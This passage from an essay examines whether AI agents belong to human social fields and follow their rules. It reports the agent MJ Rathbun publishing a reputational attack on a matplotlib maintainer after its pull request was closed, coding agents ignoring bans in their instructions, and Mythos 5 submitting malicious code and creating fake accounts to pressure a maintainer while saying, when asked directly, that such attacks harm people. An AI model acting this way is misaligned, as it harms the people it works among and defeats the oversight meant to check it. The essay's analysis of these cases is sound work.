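The two cases suggest a rough rule that an agent should generally follow a local custom that adds a restriction to the law, as the custom on beginners' tasks did. It should be much more reluctant to follow one that removes a legal protection, especially when the people losing it have little power to object. The rule needs exceptions for emergencies and for seriously unjust laws, though an ordinary limit on working hours is clearly not such a law. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide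 or slavery, but they find other cases harder, such as taxes that mainly harm a minority with little political power. If each AI system chose which laws to obey, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights as one possible standard for such choices.

### Whether the agent belongs to the field

Moore's social fields can enforce their rules because the people in them, such as the dress contractors, have something to lose. The AI agent MJ Rathbun had no income at stake, and its operator could have restarted it under another name with the same abilities. The sanctions that bind a human contributor therefore have little effect unless they reach the operator.

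In this case they barely did, because the operator was anonymous. Shambaugh argues that institutions built on reputation stop working when nobody can trace an action to a person. To use invented numbers, if public blame would cost a programmer $10,000 in lost work, someone contributing under their own name risks the full amount. An operator with a 2% chance of exposure faces an expected loss of $200, and can run many agents at once.

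404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar agent that published several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. The posts are weak evidence that the ban harmed the agent. Language models learn from text in which people complain about such treatment, so an agent could write like a member who has lost standing without having been harmed.

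In the dress trade, people could sanction each other. Matplotlib's contributors could hardly sanction MJ Rathbun, but the agent could sanction them. It attacked the reputation of Shambaugh, who had no anonymous account to protect him. The agent acted within the field without depending on it, so it resembled an outside force more than a member.

Projects mostly deal with this by treating the human as the member and the agent as a tool. Under webpack's policy, the contributor is always the author and answers for the whole contribution. The rules of Google Benchmark, a tool for measuring software speed, require that all contributions come from "conscious, sentient beings", according to a copy hosted by Pigweed. Projects that treat the human as the member don't have to decide what an agent can lose, or whether AI systems are conscious, since the person submitting the code meets that requirement.

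Shambaugh's own reply was less clear-cut. In some respects he treated the agent like a newcomer who had misbehaved. He addressed it directly, explained the policy, and told it that it would have done better to ask for an explanation first. He said that personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because people and agents were still developing norms for dealing with each other. However, he also wrote that whoever had deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct.

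Holding the operator responsible works only if someone can find the operator. Matplotlib's maintainers can report a user to GitHub, much as the rancher Frank Ellis's neighbours turned to the county supervisor. Kolt and colleagues recommend registering AI models and identifying particular AI systems, which would make it easier to trace an agent to a person. But identification would also expose operators who have good reasons for anonymity, such as fear of a repressive government.

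An agent could come closer to membership if it kept one identity for years and slowly earned permissions that a project could take away. MJ Rathbun had memory files that lasted between sessions, so it could in principle have recorded what the maintainers taught it. But a record of lost permissions would restrain an agent only if it were designed to try to keep its permissions and its operator could not replace it with a fresh copy.

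### When an agent knows the rule and breaks it

Since sanctions have so little effect on agents, Kolt and colleagues suggest designing them to take what Hart called the internal point of view, so that they follow the law even when breaking it would bring no penalty. The same approach could extend to a project's rules. It is hard to tell, however, whether a model has this disposition or merely describes the rule correctly when asked.

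In Yang and colleagues' test, most of the coding agents ignored a ban in their instructions. MJ Rathbun may not have known matplotlib's policy when it opened its pull request. But Shambaugh had told it why he was closing the request before it wrote the blog post, so ignorance of the policy cannot explain the attack.

During AISI's test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model frequently attacked in simulated replays, even in cases where it answered, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

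Operators and developers therefore have to observe what an agent does when following a rule would keep it from finishing its task, because they cannot rely on a questionnaire to find out which rules it will follow. They can also restrict what it can do alone, for instance by requiring a person to approve anything it sends to people outside the operator's team. This is slower, and it helps only if the person reads what they approve. Matplotlib already required a maintainer's consent before any code entered the library, but the agent could publish whatever it wrote on the blog without anyone's approval.
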